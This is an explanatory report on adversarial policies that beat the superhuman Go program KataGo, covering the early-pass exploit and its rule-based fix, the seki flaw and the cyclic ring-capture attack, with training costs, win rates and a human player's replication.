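# Cyclic-group attacks on superhuman Go programs: many exploits, one shared weakness

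## Go, KataGo and opponents trained to beat it

Cyclic-group attacks are strategies that defeat Go programs far stronger than any human. The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards, but it leads the program into building a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring, which the program then fails to defend. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the attack by training a neural network to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo's developer and outside researchers have since tried several repairs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three of them and trained new opponents that beat each one (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). Most of these opponents again relied on a ring.

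### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact does not connect them. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling that liberty, which removes all its stones from the board. Captured stones come off before the new stone's liberties are counted, so a player may place a stone on a point with no liberties if this captures something.

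An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone in either one would have no liberty and capture nothing. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it, even though its stones may stay on the board for another hundred moves. Much of the skill of the game lies in judging in advance which groups are alive and which are dead, and good players play elsewhere once they are sure.

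When Black captures a single stone, White could sometimes recapture immediately and restore the previous position, and the two players could repeat this forever. This situation is called a ko. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that Black has to answer. A superko rule goes further and forbids any move that recreates any earlier position in the game.

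A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then counts their stones on the board plus the empty points bordered only by their stones. White receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor (2014) reduced the rules to ten short ones that suit computers well. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but the programs in these experiments score the board automatically. Wang and colleagues used the Tromp-Taylor rules with a komi of 6.5, modified to clear enemy stones from inside "pass-alive" groups before scoring. Under the rules of KataGo (2021), a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it with any number of moves in a row.

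### A race to capture

Sometimes two neighbouring groups confine each other so that neither can make two eyes. Each can then survive only by capturing the other first. In the position below, X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point. Row 1 is the edge of the board, and the outer stones belong to safe groups.

```
3   O O O O X X X X
2   O X X X O O O X
1   O . . . . . . X
    A B C D E F G H
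```

Black's three stones at B2, C2 and D2 have three liberties, at B1, C1 and D1. White's three stones at E2, F2 and G2 also have three, at E1, F1 and G1. With equal counts, whoever moves first wins. Black plays G1, White B1, Black F1 and White C1. Both groups are now in atari, but Black moves next and captures all three white stones by playing E1. If Black had played the first move elsewhere, White would have captured Black's three stones instead. With a fourth liberty, Black could have won even if White had moved first.

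An error of one liberty can therefore reverse the result. Expert players count the liberties of each part of the fighting groups and add them up, as Teigo Nakamura describes in a mathematical analysis of such races. Real races are harder than this one because the two sides may share liberties, gain new ones or fight a ko. Some also end in a standoff (seki), in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Judging the ring-shaped groups that KataGo loses is the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

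### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that resembles DeepMind's AlphaZero but needs much less computation to train. AlphaZero had reached superhuman play without human game records. KataGo uses a neural network that takes in a board position and produces several outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to every legal move, with high probabilities for moves that look promising. The value output estimates the chance of winning. Other outputs predict the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu added these because a win or loss alone carries little information, while ownership predictions let training locate the part of the board that the network misjudged.

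KataGo then searches. Starting from the current position it builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition is a playout. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. At every branch the search follows the move *a* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + 1.1\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here *Q_a* is the average predicted result over the positions searched so far after that move, *p_a* is the move's probability from the policy output, *n_a* is the number of playouts it has received, and *n* is the total number of playouts for all moves at that branch. The first term favours moves with good predicted results, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few playouts so far. When the visits run out, KataGo picks a move at random, with higher probability for moves that received more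 playouts.

A small calculation shows how the network's outputs steer the search. Suppose that after 100 playouts a natural-looking move has a policy probability of 0.7, 80 playouts and an average value of 0.90. Its total is 0.90 + 1.1 × 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.995. A quiet move that would rescue an endangered group has a policy probability of 0.01, one playout and the same value of 0.90, so its total is 0.90 + 1.1 × 0.01 × 10/2, or 0.955. The next playout therefore goes to the natural move. The rescue will get many playouts only if its value rises above that of the alternatives, which cannot happen while the network rates the endangered group as safe in every continuation. More playouts help because a deeper tree may reach positions where the danger is obvious, but the number needed depends on how far ahead those positions are.

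### Self-play and superhuman strength

KataGo learned Go by self-play. It began with random moves, played both sides of millions of games and used the results to train its own network. Leaving aside the extra outputs, training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss} = 1.5\,H(z,\hat z) + H(\pi,\hat\pi) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *H(p, q)* = −Σ *p* log *q* is the cross-entropy, which grows as a prediction *q* moves away from its target *p*. The first term penalises the value output for a wrong prediction *ẑ* of the actual result *z*. The second pulls the policy output *π̂* towards *π*, the distribution of playouts over moves that the search produced. The last term, with a very small constant *λ*, keeps the network's weights *θ* small. Search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so a network that imitates the search improves, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.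 Wu's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 V100 graphics processors and generated 4.2 million games. By 2022 volunteers had contributed far more computing. Wang and colleagues call the strongest network of that year Latest, and Tseng and colleagues call it base-victim. Wang and colleagues estimate that it took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of work by one V100) and 56.6 million games to train.

There were good reasons to expect self-play to remove weaknesses. A program that plays against itself always faces an opponent strong enough to punish its mistakes, so training should expose and remove any exploit that is easy to discover. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In image recognition, training on adversarial examples had offered a partial defence, and every self-play game in Go is adversarial. Research on real-world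 games also suggested that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players improve.

None of these arguments is a guarantee for KataGo. The convergence proofs concern idealised procedures, whereas a real network plays a finite number of games, which can cover only a tiny part of Go's roughly 10^172 positions. Self-play can also leave shared errors uncorrected, because if both sides misjudge the same kind of position, neither will try to create it and the error won't lose them games. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the trouble with rings. They suggest that playing an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network with a way of judging groups that works almost everywhere but fails badly on a rare shape.

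"Superhuman" refers to strength against ordinary opponents, and it depends on the amount of search. The usual measure is the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Wang and colleagues estimated the 2022 network at about 2738 points without search, the level of a weak professional, at 3063 with 8 visits and at 4500 with 512. The top-ranked human was then rated 3845. Wang and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for this network at about 128 visits, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 64 for the strongest network of December 2023. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

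These ratings are inferred in several steps. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. Twenty straight wins support a win rate of only about 83% at the usual confidence level, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the margin at 512 visits is wide enough to allow for considerable error. The method also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. This seems to hold well enough for normal play, but it fails once an opponent has trained to beat one particular program.

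### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues call that opponent the adversary and the program under attack the victim. During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Outside the game, the attacker may run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but may not inspect the weights or compute gradients through them. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. They also assume that the victim does not learn from its losses, as is normal for a released network. In 2022 Lan and colleagues gave the attacker more power and made KataGo play poorly by adding two chosen moves to the board, but an attacker who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win.

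Training proceeds by victim-play. The adversary plays game after game against the frozen victim, and its network learns only from the turns on which it was itself to move. Data from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo, which is not the aim. The adversary of 2022 was small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels against the victim's 40 and 256. It also started from random weights. The rules of access ruled out copying the victim's weights, and a random start left the adversary free to wander into odd strategies that a competent Go player would never try. (Tseng and colleagues usually started from an existing adversary instead, which saves a great deal of computing.)

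The adversary also searches before it moves, normally with 600 visits. Its search method, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), treats the two players differently because the opponent is not a copy of the adversary, as it would be in ordinary self-play. Where the adversary is to move, the search follows a formula like the one above, using the adversary's own network. Where the victim is to move, the search draws a reply from the policy output of the victim's network. The averages exclude positions in which the victim is to move, unless the game is already over there. The search therefore looks for moves that are good against what KataGo will probably do, even if a sensible opponent would refute them at once.

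This standard version, A-MCTS-S, assumes the victim plays straight from its policy, but the real victim may search thousands of positions before it moves. A recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. This models the victim much better but multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues used it mainly for analysis.

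A randomly initialised network loses practically every game to a strong victim, but the ownership and score targets that Wu had built into KataGo let the adversary learn something even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a sequence of ever harder victims. KataGo's developer publishes the networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one and move on when it won more than half its games. In the longer of their two main runs, the curriculum had 28 stages. It went from a 6-block network to the strongest one, all without search, and then raised the victim's visits from 1 to 131,072. Once the victim had 2 visits, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to move on.

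### Exploit or stronger play

A high win rate would not by itself show that KataGo has a flaw, because the winner could simply be a better Go player, such as a copy of KataGo that was trained for longer or searches more deeply. To help rule this out, Wang and colleagues report how much compute each adversary used. But a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player with little compute, so they also test for non-transitivity. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary.

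The adversary that attacks rings won about 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4096 visits, but it is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 points with White. Wang and colleagues then put it on the public server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. If strength were a single scale, its win rate against KataGo would place it some 600 Elo points above KataGo and out of reach of every human. Because a player with that mastery of Go would not lose to novices, the adversary's wins must come from something particular to KataGo.

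The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, which favoured the humans because it planned for moves that no novice would make. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human would have changed much, because their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. Their conjecture seems reasonable, since a strong player can beat a beginner without an accurate model of how the beginner plays.

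### Attacks, variants and weaknesses

The test shows that an adversary exploits some error in its victim, but not which error, so two adversaries that both pass may exploit the same one. This report therefore distinguishes three terms. An attack is a way of playing that reliably makes a given victim lose through a blunder. A variant is an attack that shares another attack's reliance on a ring-shaped group but differs from it in board shape or move order. A weakness is the error of judgement in the victim that makes an attack work, and many attacks may exploit the same weakness.

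The game records show the attacks, but the weakness behind them has to be inferred, and the researchers have described the same games in more than one way. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists two "qualitatively new" strategies among those that beat the repaired programs. One of these, the "atari" attack, leads the victim to build a large ring with connections that the adversary then threatens to cut. Tseng and colleagues classify the same adversary's strategy as a cyclic attack, and conclude that most of the reliable attacks they found are "different realizations of the same overall class". Both descriptions fit the games, because a new shape on the board may expose a new error or be another route to an old one that the repair didn't fix. A thousand wins by one adversary may also all exploit the same mistake, so it is unclear how many separate weaknesses these games reveal.

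## The pass attack and its fix

In the first exploit that Wang and colleagues found, in 2022, the adversary led KataGo to pass too early and then passed in reply, which ended the game while the score favoured the adversary. The pass attack does not involve a ring, but it is a useful standard of comparison for the later attacks that do, because an experiment established why KataGo lost.

### Why KataGo passes and loses

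*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the adversary claims one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and places a few weak stones in KataGo's area. The position below shows such a game in miniature, on a 7 by 7 board. The adversary is Black (X), KataGo is White (O), the komi is 6.5 and it is White's turn.

```
7   . . . . . . .
6   . . . . . . .
5   . . O O O O O
4   . . O X X X X
3   . . O X . . .
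2   . . O X . . .
1   X . O X . . .
    A B C D E F G
```

Black's corner is worth 16 points, counting seven stones and nine empty points. The black stone at A1 is dead, since White can capture it with moves at A2 and B1, and Black cannot save it. Two human players would agree on this and remove the stone. White would then have 33 points on the board plus 6.5 for komi, and would win by 23.5.

Suppose White passes instead and Black passes too. The 23 empty points outside Black's corner form a single region that touches both White's wall and the stone at A1, so under area scoring they count for neither player. Black has 16 points plus one for the stone, and White has nine stones plus komi, or 15.5. Black wins by 1.5 points. The modified rules do not clear the stone at A1, because White's wall is not pass-alive. If White passed forever, Black could fill the outer area and capture the wall. White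 could have won with two more moves, which would have lost it no points under area scoring.

KataGo's network fails to detect this danger almost every time. In a sample of 250 games without search, Wang and colleagues found that it passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, though it was one move from losing by about 86. A neural network can judge this position accurately. Shortly before the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network had a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's, or typical errors of about 2 and 223 points.

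Wang and colleagues conjecture that the games look too different from those in KataGo's self-play. A participant in a November 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, offered a more specific explanation. In its training games, KataGo did not have to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory. The adversary's positions look like ones where passing is safe for that reason, although the surrounding groups are not pass-alive. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

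### Training cost and the effect of search

The strongest pass adversary, using 600 visits, won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against Latest playing without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train Latest. It trained against a short curriculum of six KataGo networks, the first taken from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's own training. As the adversary specialised in beating the last network, its win rate against the first fell to around 22%.

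Scattering stones at random does not work nearly as well as the trained adversary. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs for comparison, including one that plays random legal moves as close to the edge as it can. That program won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. But the simple programs won mostly through komi and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

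A little search is enough to defend KataGo against the pass attack. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 200 visits, and it won all 160 games against a victim without search. Against a victim with 8 visits, it won 15.3%. Part of this drop came from the adversary's standard search method, A-MCTS-S, which does not simulate the victim's search. With A-MCTS-R, which does, the adversary won 87.8% of games against a victim with 8 visits, but only 8% against one with 16. It won none when the victim had 32 or more visits, and giving the adversary more search did not help.

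Search works so well here because the refutation is only two moves deep. If KataGo passes and the adversary does too, the game ends, and the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. A few visits are usually enough to reach that position and find that the pass loses.

The first version of the work claimed a win rate above 80% even at 64 visits. According to a participant in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, could reproduce the bad passes without search but not with even a tiny amount of search. For the second version, Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with settings closer to ordinary matches. The pass attack therefore fails well before Latest has enough search to be superhuman.

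### The dispute over scoring rules

Many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost these games, because it was far ahead by the rules that people use and passed when it had nothing left to gain. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one frequent player attributed the result to the automatic scoring and suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules. He pointed out that between humans, a disagreement about dead stones would lead to more play. Another participant thought the early pass was a virtue, because KataGo exists to serve human players, who don't want to sit through the capture of every dead stone.

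Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under, and that they had configured it to use them. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and training varied them from game to game. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common in training as any other set. The researchers had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's two lead authors, added in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that they had not changed KataGo's scoring code, and that KataGo's territory was not pass-alive when the games ended.

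The effect of search is better evidence than KataGo's training history. KataGo stops passing within a few dozen visits. If it were passing because it was playing for a win under human rules, a deeper search under the same settings would give it no reason to stop. The player who had suspected a rules mismatch withdrew his claim after checking the definition of pass-alive, and wrote that it was surprising that self-play had left such a weakness.

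Some participants still made a narrower objection, that the error needed no repair because the policy output exists to suggest moves for the search, and search already corrects it. One of them argued that training KataGo to avoid the error might take up capacity in the network or make the program tiresome to play against, with no gain in realistic games. This is a fair point about practical importance, since hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits, but both sides now accept that the error exists. One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion that the attack was "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network", and that early results suggested there were other attacks that did not depend on scoring.

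### A rule against early passing

To find such attacks, the researchers had to stop new adversaries from relearning the pass trick. They added a "pass-alive defence" to KataGo's code, which sets the probability of passing to zero after each search unless the victim has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. Pass-alive territory is a region surrounded only by a player's pass-alive groups, where every point, or all but one, is next to one of those groups, so the opponent has no room to build a living group there. The program finds these regions with an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

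The defence also forbids the victim from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. Otherwise KataGo, unable to pass, might fill its own liberties until it lost the territory.

In the miniature above, White could no longer pass, because the outer region is not pass-alive territory. White would have to keep playing there, and would win once it had captured the stone at A1 or made its own groups pass-alive. In real games, the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended network, and Wang and colleagues also report a run of 1,600 losses. KataGo won once it could no longer pass early, which shows that the early pass had caused its earlier defeats.

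The defence weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. The defended network won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, a loss of about 30 Elo points. The defence also annoys human opponents, because it makes the program play on in games that are already decided.

### The seki exploit

In some positions, passing is the only good move. The usual example is seki, a standoff in a race to capture. In the diagram below, row 1 is the edge of the board and the outer stones again belong to safe groups.

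```
4   O O O O X X X X
3   O X X X O O O X
2   O X X . O O O X
1   O X X . O O O X
    A B C D E F G H
```

The enclosed black group and the enclosed white group share the same two liberties, D1 and D2. If Black plays D1, both groups have only D2 left, and White captures eight black stones by playing there. If White starts, Black captures the white group in the same way. Both players should leave the position alone and pass once the rest of the board is settled.

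The defended KataGo is not allowed to do this. The rule forbids passing while there are legal moves outside the victim's pass-alive territory, and D1 and D2 are such moves because neither group in a seki is pass-alive. Wang and colleagues give an example from a full game with a seki in the lower left corner and KataGo to play as Black. With 128 visits, the undefended network passes and goes on to win by 8.5 points, while the defended network plays one of the two shared liberties. White can then take the other liberty and capture the black stones, which gives White the whole corner and a win by 25.5 points, a swing of 34 points.

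The researchers found this flaw when they trained an adversary against the defended network, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. The adversary beat the defended network by repeatedly setting up similar sekis, but it lost to the undefended one.

### Counting these flaws

The two exploits are easy to tell apart because a single switch, the pass-alive defence, has opposite effects on them.

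| Adversary | KataGo without the defence | KataGo with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | Wins 99.9% of games (no search) | Loses all 1,000 games |
| Seki adversary | Loses | Wins by setting up sekis |

The two adversaries exploit different errors, since the defence that stopped the first made the second possible. The pass attack works because the network judges a lost position as won and passes when it should play. In the seki example, the undefended network correctly passes, and the defended program loses because a rule forces it to play. Both failures involve passing, but they need different repairs. A repair for seki would have to allow some passes that the present rule forbids, without allowing the early passes that lose to the first adversary.

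The defence changes only the choice of move after the search and leaves the network's weights as they were, so the network may still predict a win by more than a hundred points in a position where a pass would lose. Wang and colleagues could guarantee that the adversary would no longer win by getting KataGo to pass early, because an early pass is a single, recognisable move that a program can forbid. They had no comparable rule against their next adversary, which beat the defended KataGo by capturing ring-shaped groups.

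## The original cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training procedure against KataGo networks that had the pass-alive defence. They call the resulting adversary the cyclic-adversary, and Tseng and colleagues call it base-adversary. It typically falls far behind early in the game, then wins by capturing one large ring of KataGo's stones.

### Capturing a ring

The invented position below shows the trap on a small part of the board. KataGo is Black (X), the adversary is White (O), and the outer white stones belong to safe groups.

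```
6   O O O O O O O O
5   O X X X X X . O
4   O X O O O X O O
3   O X O . X X . O
2   O X X X X X O O
1   O O O O O O O O
    A B C D E F G H
```

Black's fifteen stones form a closed ring around four white stones, the inside group. White's outer stones surround the ring. The inside group has one liberty, at D3, and the ring has three, at D3, G3 and G5.

Black can capture the inside group at any time by playing D3. This leaves four empty points inside the ring, enough for two eyes even if White moves next. If White plays C4 or D4, Black plays the other and the ring is alive.

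If Black plays elsewhere instead, White fills G5 and then G3, which leaves the ring in atari with D3 as its only liberty. If Black still doesn't play D3, White plays there and captures all fifteen stones. White gains nothing by playing D3 earlier, because the stone would capture nothing and take the inside group's last liberty.

A human player would capture the inside group in time. Tseng and colleagues call this a trivial defence against several later versions of the attack, because the inside groups have few liberties and the adversary cannot protect them. The same principle applies in real games, but the victim has to start earlier because both groups usually take more moves to capture than in this miniature.

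### A game in stages

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the defended Latest network played Black with 1,600 visits per move, well above the superhuman threshold, and the adversary played White. White opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo already estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White began to build the inside group, a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and let Black take the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

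At move 74 White started using the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded Black's position in the top left, while Black formed an isolated group that looped around and connected to itself. Such groups are rare in normal play, but this adversary produces them consistently.

At move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and would then have won by a huge margin. Several simple moves would have worked, and the team's Go expert thought that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found one. Black played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the victim in these games often still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after its loss has become irreversible.

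KataGo gains a real lead from the opening, and surrounding a weak group is usually good play, so the attack does not require KataGo to make an obviously bad move at every stage. KataGo makes the decisive mistake when the ring is in danger and it plays elsewhere.

### Win rates with and without search

In the main tests the adversary used 600 visits per move against the strongest KataGo network of 2022.

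| Victim | Visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest with pass-alive defence | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest without the defence | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest with pass-alive defence | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest without the defence | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest without the defence | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Latest without the defence | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

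The defence had introduced a flaw of its own, which the seki adversary exploited. The cyclic adversary wins just as reliably against the undefended network, so it must be exploiting a different flaw. Wang and colleagues also checked that it does not win any games with the pass trick.

A test across board sizes links the adversary's wins to the ring. The adversary had trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and the researchers ran it at each size against Latest with 8,192 visits. It built its ring only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it won only on those boards.

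Search weakens this attack much less than it weakened the pass attack, which failed completely once KataGo had 32 visits. Ten million visits is more than a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used in its games against professionals. The results at one million and ten million visits are less precise than the others because each comes from 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so these games alone don't establish that the adversary's win rate drops between the two settings. KataGo also ran many search threads in parallel to finish these games in reasonable time, which makes it slightly weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, the adversary clearly wins more often than not against a program using far more search than anyone would use in a normal game.

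More search helps KataGo find the right move. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and identified the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions. KataGo played these games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits.

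The fully trained adversary sets traps that are harder to see in advance. The researchers counted the moves between the victim's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games against the victim with less search, and 8.4 in 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014) and makes sense, because a longer delay requires a deeper search to see the capture. Some of it may also reflect selection, since KataGo with so much search probably survives the shorter traps. The researchers also took five positions that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it one billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

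### Why the adversary sometimes loses

The adversary's losses show that its win rate depends partly on how well it predicts its opponent. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to the defended network with 1,600 visits. In all ten, it had got KataGo to build a complete ring or one missing a single stone.

In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. Its standard search does not model the victim's search, so it sometimes wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend and delayed the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. These escapes are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger, because most of the moves would also have been natural ways to finish a game it was winning.

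The same problem appeared with one million visits. The adversary lost nine of 50 games, and in five of these it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers replayed those five positions with the recursive version, A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the correct move in all five. Simulating 10 victim visits was enough in some positions, but one required 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The measured rates are therefore a lower limit on what this attack could achieve with a better model of the victim.

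More standard search does not help the adversary. Against the defended network with 4,096 visits, it performs best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may make it worse. This suggests that it does not win by calculating further ahead than KataGo.

### Training cost

The strongest version of the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days and about a million games to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the compute used to train Latest, while Tseng and colleagues estimate about 10%. Both papers use the same figure for the adversary's compute but different estimates for Latest's.

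The 14% comes from a lower bound on the victim's cost. KataGo's records give 6,730 GPU-days for the training run that preceded the volunteers' contribution. Latest had trained on about 2.9 billion rows of game data, roughly 2.36 times as many as the best network from that run. Wang and colleagues scaled up the cost in proportion and arrived at 15,881 GPU-days. They expected the true figure to be higher, because the volunteers ran larger networks on average and used more search per move, which makes each row more expensive. Tseng and colleagues later estimated the cost of the same network at 21,681 GPU-days. The two shares are then

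$$\frac{2{,}223}{15{,}881} \approx 14.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2{,}223}{21{,}681} \approx 10.3\%$$

The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but the compute per game was high because the victims late in the curriculum searched so deeply.

A less thorough attacker could have used much less compute. After about 750 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the defended network with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining roughly 1,000 GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that setting, although they may have helped more against victims with deeper search.

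### How the strategy changed during training

The adversary began using rings only partway through training. To see how its play developed, the Go expert looked at games from roughly every tenth of the training run, five against each of four victims. The victims were Latest with 4,096 visits, Latest without search, and two older KataGo networks without search. The older networks were checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and checkpoint 39, a small and much earlier network. All four victims had the pass-alive defence.

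At first the adversary learned to beat checkpoint 39 and made only slow progress against the others. It won by capturing stones whose liberties the victim had misjudged, but the expert found no consistent plan behind these wins. KataGo's early networks seem to have had trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 127 and Latest when they played without search. Its strategy by then was to give up most of the board and let the victim build one very large group with few liberties. Around this group it set up several kos and left many single stones in atari. The victim could have saved itself by capturing some of these stones, but it failed to detect that the large group was about to run out of liberties. Its final mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts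 connected. In one game, Latest lost its entire right side because it did not give up some stones at the bottom of the board to secure the rest.

The large group was sometimes a ring but more often not, so Tseng and colleagues classify the checkpoint at 227 million steps, which they call base-adv-early, as non-cyclic. It was the first version of the adversary to beat Latest without search, and its training had taken only 164 GPU-days. They later trained new adversaries from it, hoping to find different kinds of attack.

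From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings, but it struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million of the 545 million training steps. The expert thought that its early traps were too short. In successful attacks on Latest with 4,096 visits, the victim's last chance to prevent the capture came at least three moves before it, and many of the early traps were shorter than that. Towards the end of training, the adversary began to build rings with longer delays and to win consistently against search. Tseng and colleagues describe the progress as abrupt. The adversary had improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

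This one training run therefore produced at least two attacks on Latest. In both, the victim loses a large group that it has misjudged. But the earlier attack relied much more on kos and stones in atari, usually didn't involve a ring, and won almost no games when Latest used 4,096 visits. The game records aren't enough to determine whether a single error in the network causes both attacks.

### Attacks on early and late networks

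An attack that worked on one KataGo network often failed on another. The early version of the adversary that beat checkpoint 39 did poorly against checkpoint 127 and Latest. The final version beat checkpoint 127 and Latest but did poorly against checkpoint 39, even though checkpoint 39 was by far the weakest of the three. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

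The Go expert proposed a simpler explanation for checkpoint 39 after watching it play against the adversary at 220 million steps. When checkpoint 39 was far ahead, it often made defensive moves, including unnecessary captures that gained fewer points than moves elsewhere. Some of these defensive moves happened to save the large group. Human beginners also defend when they don't need to, because they can't tell whether a defence is necessary. The adversary still won some games against checkpoint 39, which suggests that the network did not really understand the trap.

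If this is right, an attack's low win rate against a network does not show that the network lacks the weakness. A victim can misjudge a position and still survive because it tends to play the right move for another reason. The failure to transfer is therefore poor evidence that the networks make different errors, though the early attack on checkpoint 39 does seem to have depended on mistakes that KataGo later learned to avoid.

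### Human players use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records and then used it without computer help. In the main test, on the KGS server, he played JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team and the strongest bot available there at the time. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93%). Fifteen games are too few to estimate the win rate precisely, but even top professionals almost never beat programs of this strength.

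Pelrine also gave the bot handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins. The bot lost games with three, five and nine stones. A human professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. In another game, KataGo used 100,000 visits per move and still lost to Pelrine.

The plan was roughly the same each time. Pelrine first built an inside group and allowed or induced the program to surround it, then surrounded the resulting ring and secured its capture before the program responded to the threat. Meanwhile, Pelrine had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

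In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had the inside group ready by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, so it could have played correctly and still fallen into the trap. White had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the ring from capture.

The nine-stone game shows how much room for error the attacker has. White found it harder to set up the inside group because Black's extra stones surrounded it from the start. By move 141 White had enclosed the ring, but the enclosure had many defects, and Black could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some of the key surrounding stones. Black did neither, and resigned at move 227 after losing the ring.

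Pelrine used the same general plan from game to game and expected the program to neglect its ring. A memorised sequence of moves could not explain these results, because he played both colours, placed the inside group in different parts of the board and had to adapt when the bot started with nine extra stones. The bot's replies also varied, and he could not consult its network to predict them. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, and others have since used it to beat several different Go programs.

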